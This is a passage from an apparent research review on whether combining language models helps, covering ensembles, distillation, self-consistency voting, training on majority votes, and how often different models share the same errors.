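Most of these ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total parameters or training computation. But the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that the ensembles must do better than the larger model beyond some size if both trends continue. On specialised material such as chess games, sheet music and formal proofs, where members disagreed more, some ensembles already did better. The weakest part of this evidence is the estimate of how much loss no model could avoid. A different estimate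 changes how fast the shared error seems to fall, and with some estimates the relative gain rises only slightly.

These findings seem to contradict Theisen and colleagues, who saw relative gains fall in the largest networks. A plausible explanation is that their large networks had memorised small training sets, and extra size beyond that point mainly made the networks more alike. Language models trained about once on a huge body of text cannot memorise most of it. If so, whether the members of an ensemble stop correcting each other's errors depends on the amount of data per parameter as well as on size.

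In either setting, members with more shared training correct each other's errors less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained some models together before letting them separate. By their fitted curve, members that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than members trained separately throughout, and those that separate only for the last tenth disagree about 82% less. Training only small add-on adapters on copies of one partly trained model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Assistants fine-tuned from one pretrained model would therefore gain much less from averaging than separately trained models.

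Ensembles also cannot supply information missing from the training data. Kim and colleagues project a loss of 3.17 even with unlimited members of unlimited size, far above the roughly 1.9 they project for unlimited text. All the members train on the same 200 million tokens, and most of their remaining error comes from what those tokens leave out.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another model or a whole ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of its parameters, and its loss was below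 the projected limit for ordinary single models of any size.

The small model was therefore always large enough to represent most of what the ensemble had learned, but ordinary training on the same data had not achieved this. For the dispute over superintelligence, this means that a single model can retain much of a benefit that first appears in a group, even without the group, at least when the benefit is better predictions.

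A control experiment suggests that a single teacher can produce much of the student's improvement. When Kim and colleagues used one 300-million-parameter model as the teacher, the student reached a loss of about 3.43, improving roughly two-thirds as much as the ensemble's student. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this kind of self-teaching as a hidden ensemble of two, since the student starts from its own random weights and combines what it learns itself with what it learns from the teacher.

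Distillation also works on reasoning tasks. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes an ensemble of 50 models whose weights are all close to those of one pretrained language model. A single model fine-tuned on the ensemble's answers did about as well as the ensemble on grade-school maths, and the distillation took about 2% as much compute as finding the ensemble. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that one model trained to imitate a majority vote over step-by-step solutions can keep the ensemble's accuracy guarantee, using only new questions without answers.

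A student gives only one set of probabilities, so its users can't see where the members of the ensemble would have disagreed. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among image networks added little to what a single network's own uncertainty already showed. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, for the larger language models they tested, disagreement was the better guide to how much avoidable error a prediction contained.

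## Does voting over many answers from one model still help?

A distilled network gives a single set of probabilities, which doesn't show where the ensemble's members disagreed. Users of a language model can see some disagreement among its answers by asking it the same question many times. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a vote over those answers.

### The method and its first results

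Wang and colleagues prompted the model with a few worked examples (eight for the arithmetic tests) so that it would write out its reasoning, and they took the most common of 40 answers. Giving more weight to attempts to which the model assigned a higher probability hardly changed the result, because it assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong attempts.

Their largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. PaLM solved 56.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K with one answer per problem, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 answers per problem.

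Wang and colleagues observed that the gains grew with model size. Their results on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, show how far that holds:

| | MultiArith, one answer | Gain from voting | Errors removed | GSM8K, one answer | Gain from voting | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 10.7% | 4.3 points | 5% | 4.1% | 3.2 points | 3% |
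| LaMDA, 137 billion | 51.8% | 23.9 points | 50% | 17.1% | 10.6 points | 13% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 94.7% | 4.6 points | 87% | 56.5% | 17.9 points | 41% |

On GSM8K, voting helped each larger model more. On MultiArith, the gain rose to 23.9 points and then fell to 4.6 for PaLM, the largest of the three models. Voting removed a growing share of errors on both tests as the models got larger, so the gain on MultiArith fell because PaLM had only 5.3 points left to gain. The models differ in training as well as size, but Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains for smaller models within the LaMDA family.

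The single answer in these comparisons is generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, which tends to be more accurate than sampling an answer at random. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with the first method, 19.7% with one random sample and 26.9% with a vote over 40 samples. Voting needs random sampling to produce different answers, so part of its gain over a single sample only makes up for the accuracy lost by sampling.

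### What more votes do to each question

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) call a question easy for a model if the right answer is its most common one, and difficult if some wrong answer is more common. They asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether the evidence supported various claims. On one claim it chose the right verdict 67% of the time, so a vote over many samples is almost always right. On another it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so such a vote is almost always wrong.

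A test usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest:

| Votes per question | Accuracy on the easy half | Accuracy on the difficult half | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
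| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

Overall accuracy rises until there are five votes and then falls, eventually to well below the score of a single answer. The reason is that the gains run out sooner than the losses. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes the accuracy on a question by

C × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

where p is the model's chance of being right on that question and C depends only on m. (With m = 1, this is the formula for three voters.) The term in square brackets is 0.16 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the difficult ones, so the effect of extra votes fades faster on the easy ones. The first two extra votes add 9.6 points on the easy half and cost 4.8 on the difficult half. Between five votes and seven, the gain is 2.5 points and the loss 2.8.

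Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in practice when they increased GPT-3.5's votes from 2 to 1,000 on the 500 claims from which the two examples come. Voting accuracy rose steadily on the easy claims and fell steadily on the difficult ones.

With unlimited votes, the voting score is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. This score rises when a model learns to favour the right answer on questions where it used to favour a wrong one. If the model instead becomes more consistent on questions where its most common answer was already right, its single-answer score rises but its score with unlimited votes stays the same, so the gain from voting shrinks.

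### Weak models on hard questions, strong models on easy ones

Voting does little for a model when most of a test's questions are difficult for it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question at least 64 times. A vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. On the worst-hit questions, voting lowered accuracy by 46 or 47 points.

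Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that gained tended to gain more than the others lost. Many of the losses also matter little. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the vote takes away that 5%, and Bahuguna counts the question as harmed. Still, voting removed only about 4% of Qwen's errors and 6% of Llama's. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the result, Qwen didn't gain at all.

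Here Llama's weakness limited the gain. Even on the questions where its answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement among a model's answers is not a good sign of accuracy on questions far beyond its ability, although Wang and colleagues had found that it was for PaLM-era models on grade-school maths.

Loo tested the opposite case, strong models on questions they nearly always answer correctly, and reported two results. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The other came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Flash-Lite answered each question with up to 20 samples, and using all 20 improved its accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question.

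Voting cut Pro's errors by four-fifths, but this gain of 1.6 points also comes from very few questions, at most eight on a test of 500. We can't tell from so few questions whether voting had become less able to correct a strong model's mistakes. But on these tests, it no longer improved accuracy enough to justify generating the extra answers.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and slipped beyond 15. Loo suggests that extra samples add noise on problems the model already solves. That doesn't explain a drop under plain voting, where more samples make the right answer more likely to win if the model usually gets the question right. But Loo had a second model pick the answer instead of counting votes, and that model may have chosen less well as the number of attempts grew. The drop could also come from a few questions with a common wrong answer, or from chance.

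*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a test with a larger sample. Frontier and small models answered practice questions for the admission exam for American law schools, with a majority vote over each model's five answers to a question. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the 1,037 questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option every time. Voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on 18 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which raised its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

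The small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% to 45% of questions, and voting improved their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points. For one of them, voting corrected 98 wrong answers and replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones. The frontier models had few errors left, so their absolute gains were bound to be smaller, but that doesn't explain why their remaining errors were so uniform. Voting can't correct a mistake that a model repeats in all five answers, however much room the test leaves for improvement.

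### How training absorbs the gain

One likely cause of this uniformity is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason. The model attempts each practice question several times, and a program checks the answers. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a large vote usually returns the right answer. Training that raises that rate to 95% makes a single attempt nearly as reliable as the vote.

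Developers can also use the vote to train the model. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes an early version, in which a model answers practice questions many times and developers train it further on the attempts that lead to the most common answer. This requires no answer key. *SeRL* (2025), which presents a method for training with little data, states that the goal is for a single response after training to be as accurate as a vote over many responses was before.

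*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses majority votes to train a model on the same questions it has to answer. In each round, the model answers a question many times, and a program finds the most common answer. Training treats that answer as correct, so every attempt that reached it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the voting gain such training absorbs. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, twice on the same practice questions. One run rewarded right answers and the other rewarded agreement with the majority of 16 attempts. After 20 steps they tested both versions on MATH-500:

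| Change from the untrained model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Rewarded for agreeing with the majority | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |

Both rewards improved a single answer far more than they improved the vote, so the advantage of voting over a single answer shrank by about 16 points in the first run and 21 in the second. The vote did not get worse in either run, but the single answer caught up with it, much as a distilled student catches up with an ensemble.

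The model's attempts also became more alike. During the run with true answers, the share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% on the practice questions, while that answer was right about as often as before (34% at the start, 37% at the end). The comparison is rough because the questions changed from step to step, but it suggests that much of the training made the model more consistent without changing which answer it favoured.

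Voting still helped a lot on problems the model often got wrong. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, the versions trained on true answers scored 34% with one answer and 59% with a vote over 64 answers, averaged over two runs of ten steps. Training had reduced the gain from voting mainly on the easier problems.

### How a model can learn from its own wrong votes

In one experiment with test-time reinforcement learning, a model's single answers became more accurate on average than a large vote had been before training. This could not have happened if training only made the model repeat its most common answers. According to Wilson and colleagues, the vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, originally scored 66.4% on MATH-500. After training, the model's average single answer scored higher than that, and the vote reached 85.2%.

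In their own experiment, the untrained model's majority was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change from drawing new samples alone. Only one of the 134 problems appeared word for word in the practice questions, and two others closely resembled questions there. Leaving out all three changes the result by less than its margin of error, so the model must have learned something from other problems that helped on these.

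Their explanation is that each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies one change to the entire model. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and many wrong labels do harm only if they push the model in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by deliberately corrupting the answer key. They measured how closely the resulting update matched the right direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the score stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped 20% systematically, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. When they flipped 31% this way, the update pointed slightly away from the right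 direction. The errors in real majority votes behaved like the random ones.

This applies the logic of the jury theorem to practice questions instead of voters. A model can improve by training on its own votes even if they are often wrong, as long as its errors on different questions have little in common. An error shared by many questions would survive the training. However, the experiment covers only short runs with one model, and Qwen models are known to improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

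Training on votes can also go wrong on individual questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more common and then wins later votes by a larger margin. It proposes checking answers with a tool before trusting the consensus. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the reward is reliable only while the right answer holds a majority, and that further training makes that answer less likely once the majority is lost. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards every minority answer, including correct ones, which matters most on complex problems.

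Wilson and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. At the start of the run that used majority votes, the share of attempts that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By the end, it was 15 points higher. In the run that used true answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

### What training does to coverage

Reinforcement learning affects voting accuracy differently from coverage, which is the share of questions a model gets right in at least one of several attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) starts from the common finding that models trained with verifiable rewards do better on a single attempt, but the same models without this training catch up and then solve more questions when given enough attempts.

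If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | Average, one attempt | Average coverage, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 74% |

Training has made the model better at the first question and worse at the second. With one attempt, the improvement outweighs the loss. With 64 attempts, the model would have solved the first question even without the training, so only the loss on the second affects the result.

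*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that such losses are unavoidable in a simplified model of training. In this setup, a language model uses the same stock of strategies for all questions, and training only changes how often it uses each one. When different strategies suit different questions, any change that raises the average single-attempt score must lower the chance of success on some question. If that chance falls on the hardest questions, the untrained model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts. The proof assumes that training creates no new strategies.

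This loss doesn't affect the result of a vote. In the example, 64 votes would almost certainly fail on the second question both before and after training, because the right answer was never common. The loss matters to someone who can recognise a right answer, for instance by running a program or checking a proof. Training may make the model less useful to them as a source of alternatives, even though it makes the model more reliable.

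### Reasoning models on harder tests

Models that reason at length before answering are now the usual choice for difficult problems, so the value of voting depends largely on what it adds to them. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by running two Qwen3 models with and without it. Each comparison uses the same network, so differences in training or size can't explain the result. Althoubi ran five tests, with eight answers to each question, and also tested four other models.

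Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the larger model coincided 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. The rate increased for both models on all five tests. Reasoning also reduced mistakes, which could explain the increase if the only problems it still failed were those with one tempting wrong answer. But wrong answers also coincided more often with reasoning on the problems that both modes had failed at least twice, wherever there were enough of these to compare, which was nearly every case.

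On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the four others. The reasoning models gained fewer points on average (1.1, compared with 3.5) because they had fewer errors to remove. They already solved about 96% of problems with one answer, compared with about 86% for the others.

On two harder tests, the reasoning models gained more from voting even in absolute terms. They gained 9.2 points on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, while the other models gained 4.7. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning models gained 5.3 points and the others 3.5. The other models gained more on the remaining two tests. Across the four tests other than MATH-500 combined, voting gave the reasoning models 16% of the available improvement and the others 9%.

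Althoubi traces this to two opposing effects. Reasoning models' errors are more alike, so voting less often picks the right answer when fewer than half of the answers are right. It did so on about 10% of such questions for the reasoning models and 14% for the others, though there were too few of them for a firm comparison. But reasoning also makes such questions less common. For the two Qwen3 models, the share of such questions fell from 37% to 14% on average.

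The reasoning models and the others come partly from different families, which weakens the group comparison. When reasoning was switched on in the same Qwen3 models, their gain from voting, averaged over all five tests, fell from 4.6 points to 2.8, while their single-answer accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning by itself makes voting useless. But the models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results can't settle whether the largest models still benefit on questions they often fail. The law-school test can't settle this either, because its frontier models answered almost everything correctly.

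Since voting hurts on some questions and is wasted on others, it would help to know in advance when to use it. Bahuguna used agreement among a few early samples to decide when to draw more. This saved some computation but was no more accurate than always taking 64 votes. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident in. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted vote chose a different answer only 1.5% of the time, and it was right in little more than half of those cases.

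Althoubi's figures also allow a rough comparison between voting and longer reasoning as uses of computation. On MATH-500, with reasoning off, eight answers from Qwen3-8B took about 9,600 tokens per problem, and the vote scored 89.4%. With reasoning on, one answer took about 5,300 tokens and scored 94.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% with eight short answers and 95.8% with one long answer, which used fewer tokens in total. Voting over eight long answers raised the smaller model's score to 96.4% but took about 42,000 tokens per problem.

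## Do stronger models make the same mistakes, so that different models can no longer correct each other?

When one model repeats a mistake in all its answers, a different model that doesn't share the mistake might still correct it. Several studies have therefore measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and whether this happens more often as models improve.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

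*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined three datasets. The first, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. The second, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

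If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose randomly among the wrong options, they will match a third of the time. On HELM, models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, matched 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models. Undisclosed reuse of models may therefore explain some of the similarity.

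A regression estimated how accuracy and shared origins affect this matching rate. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers match on about 60% of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted rate rises to 74%. Having the same developer adds only two points. Accuracy has a smaller effect on the Hugging Face questions, where the same increase adds five points, while sharing a developer adds nearly seven and sharing a base architecture nearly eight.

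Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected if each kept its accuracy but scattered its errors at random:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

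A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 92% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.77. If each is right 95% of the time, it is only 0.17, because most of their agreement comes from being right. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

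Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. For example, the similarity between a Falcon model and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data, in which case some of the convergence comes from shared training methods rather than ability.

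They also doubt that changing a model's architecture would restore much diversity, but their figures seem slightly more encouraging. A Falcon model with a different architecture, Mamba, had a similarity of only 0.07 with the same Llama model after instruction training.

Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. Any group of forecasters will share some errors, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the models.

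### Whether difficult questions explain the similarity

As a model improves, its remaining errors tend to be concentrated in questions that are hard, misleading or wrongly marked. Two strong models could therefore share a larger fraction of their errors even if their reasoning has not become more similar.

A hypothetical test has 100 four-option questions. Ten are so misleading that every model picks the same wrong option. On the other 90, models err independently, and a model that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random. Weaker models get 30% of these 90 questions wrong, and stronger models get 5% wrong.

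| | Accuracy of each model | Same answer when both are wrong | CAPA similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 63% | 70% | 0.23 |
| Two stronger models | 86% | 99% | 0.67 |

Both measures of similarity rise sharply, but the stronger models answer the ten misleading questions exactly as the weaker ones do. Similarity rises only because the stronger models no longer make most of the errors that differed from model to model. CAPA can't detect this because its chance baseline assumes that errors are spread evenly across all questions.

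A vote fails on the ten misleading questions no matter why the models agree, but the reason matters for predicting what would help. A model trained differently could correct the others if they have grown alike because of how developers train them, but it probably couldn't if the questions would mislead almost any model.

To check whether difficulty explained their result, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, and slightly higher for the hardest questions. In the imaginary test, nearly all the similarity would come from the hardest questions, so this is evidence against an explanation that simple. However, they averaged weak and strong models together at each level. Comparing pairs of strong models with pairs of weak models on equally difficult questions would test the explanation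 more directly.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared gaps in knowledge. If some models lack a piece of knowledge, they should fail all the questions that need it, while other models get them right. Across 24 models, Ali found little structure of this kind beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. These results suggest that models differ mainly in overall ability, not in which knowledge they lack. But if all 24 models had the same gap, the affected questions would look the same as hard ones.

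Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake, and better models will give the true answer more often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key have spread to later tests built from it.

Errors in the reference answers probably explain only part of the similarity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, after adjustments to limit the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing these questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

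Models can share errors for several reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all fifteen models failed five of the questions. One question depended on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and one involved a disputed legal doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was a general option such as "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid in favour of something more specific. Only those two failures look like a shared weakness. Another question, which only one model got right, had an answer option that contradicted itself, "thirty percent (10%)".

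Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of error rates from the effect of correlation. They asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. If the models' error rates on false statements are p₁ and p₂ and their error correlation is r, then

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

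After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, pairs of models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time. Independent errors would produce 9.3 percentage points of this overlap, and correlation between the models' errors would account for the other 4.0. Most of the shared errors therefore came from each model being wrong fairly often.

This doesn't show whether the questions or the models cause the correlation. A statement that would mislead anyone increases r just as shared training would. But the formula does show that models can share fewer errors even as their errors become more correlated. Two models with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong on only 3.1%. But each model now fails on 62% of the questions that the other gets wrong, up from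 44%, so it is less useful for correcting the other.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a hidden catch. The pairs that failed together most often consisted entirely of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the study counted joint failures without adjusting for accuracy, and models that fail often will also fail together often. Its results are therefore compatible with the finding by Goel and colleagues that stronger models are more alike.

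### The ceiling set by questions that every model fails

Similarity between pairs of models is only an indirect guide to what a larger group can achieve. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) argues for measuring the co-failure rate instead, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Neither a vote nor a router (a program that chooses which model should answer each question) can be right more often than 100% minus this rate, because if every member is wrong, any method that picks one of their answers is wrong too.

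A vote or router can therefore beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the co-failure rate. The limit doesn't apply to methods that can produce a new answer, as debate sometimes does.

Pairwise correlation doesn't determine the co-failure rate, just as it doesn't determine a majority's accuracy. In two hypothetical groups of three models, each model fails 20 out of 100 questions and any two models in the same group fail eight of the same questions, so every such pair has an error correlation of 0.25.

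| Questions out of 100 | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 64 | 56 |
| Exactly one wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Highest possible score for a router | 100 | 92 |
| Score of a majority vote | 76 | 92 |

A perfect router could answer every question correctly with group X but only 92 with group Y, yet a majority vote does better with group Y. The co-failure rate therefore limits what a group can achieve but doesn't predict how well a vote will do.

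Adding models lowers the co-failure rate only up to a point. Suppose every model fails the same 5% of questions, and each independently fails 20% of the rest. The co-failure rate is then 8.8% with two models, 5.8% with three and 5.0% with five.

Chen measured co-failure on several tests, using up to 67 models that ranged from the best available to small open ones.

| Test | Models | Questions | Questions every model failed | Best single model | Ceiling |
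|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

With only 17 joint failures, the true joint failure rate on MATH-500 could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to predict how often all 67 would fail together, and got only about 2%. This method was accurate for pairs, but its predictions were increasingly too low for larger groups. Chen concludes that there are some questions on which all the models fail, which pairwise correlations can't reveal.

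Some of the 17 failures may not have been real mistakes. The best score of 83.6% is surprisingly low, since Loo reported 98% on MATH-500 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Chen's pool included the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. A score of 98% would mean only about ten failures on the test's 500 questions. Chen acknowledges that the automatic grader can penalise models that write long answers. If it rejected every model's correct answers to a few questions, the results would look the same as if every model had got those questions wrong.

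Test format also strongly affects co-failure. Chen took 79 GPQA questions, removed the answer options and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. All the models failed the same ten questions (12.7%), whereas joint failures were almost absent in the multiple-choice version. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the models and questions common to both versions.

Lucky guesses can explain much of this difference. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. Even if only ten models guessed, the chance that all ten would be wrong is less than 6%. Near-zero co-failure on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the models know different things. Lucky guesses also make the potential gain from a router look too large, because a router can't predict which model will guess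 correctly.

The same caution applies to the Colombian law test, where at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. But if fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

### Why routers and votes fall short of the ceiling

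Even when some model in the group has the right answer, a router has to pick that model. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and a mix of fairly easy questions. The best model answered 92.3% of them correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. A simple trained router scored 90.6% on questions held back from its training, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That is about 9% of the available gain, and the margin of error includes no gain.

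Two more sophisticated routers did worse than the best single model. For the fourth router, Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose a model for each question. It chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than that model alone. It seems hard to predict from a question's wording which model will answer it correctly.

Voting avoids that choice, but it lets weak members outvote strong ones. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the same 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored two points below the group's best member on the easier questions and ten points below on MMLU-Pro.

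Weak members can lower a group's accuracy even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two weaker models on questions with two possible answers. If the weaker models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. If they are each right only 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 86.8%, which is worse than the strong model alone.

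If the best model is right 90% of the time, the vote breaks even with it when the weaker models are right 75% of the time. In general, the vote beats the best model only if the square of a weaker model's odds of being right is greater than the best model's odds. Here the weaker model's odds are 3 to 1, and the best model's are 9 to 1. If the best model is right 99% of the time, the break-even accuracy for the weaker models rises to about 91%. Voting with models that make up to nine times as many errors can still improve on the best model, but only if those errors are independent.

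In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, well above their average of 74.6% but below each of the four best models, the strongest of which scored 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. These must have played a large part, since fifteen independent voters with that average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. But if fifteen equally good models made identical errors, their vote would match each model's score, not fall below it. The vote most likely fell below the best model because the eleven weaker models could outvote the four strongest when the weaker ones shared a mistake.

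### When mixing different models helps

In mixture-of-agents, one model combines the other models' answers into a new answer, which is meant to avoid the limits of voting. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that a group of six open models outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to everyday requests.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether this success came from the variety of models. They replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the best of them, a method they call Self-MoA. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. The six models had scored between 25.4% and 53.1% alone, so most of the answers in the original mixture came from models much weaker than the best one.

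Li and colleagues also tried 13 mixtures of three specialised models on tests of general knowledge, code and maths. On each test, six answers from the best model for that subject did better than every mixture. Choosing that model requires knowing in advance which one is best for each question. When they combined the three tests and used the best all-round model throughout, two of the mixtures beat it by at most 0.35 points.

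Both the quality and diversity of the answers improved the result, but quality mattered more. On maths, raising the models' average accuracy by one standard deviation improved the result by 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity. In another experiment, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one model and then added answers from a second. Accuracy rose by about two points when the second model was equally good, but fell by more than 1.5 points when it was five points weaker.

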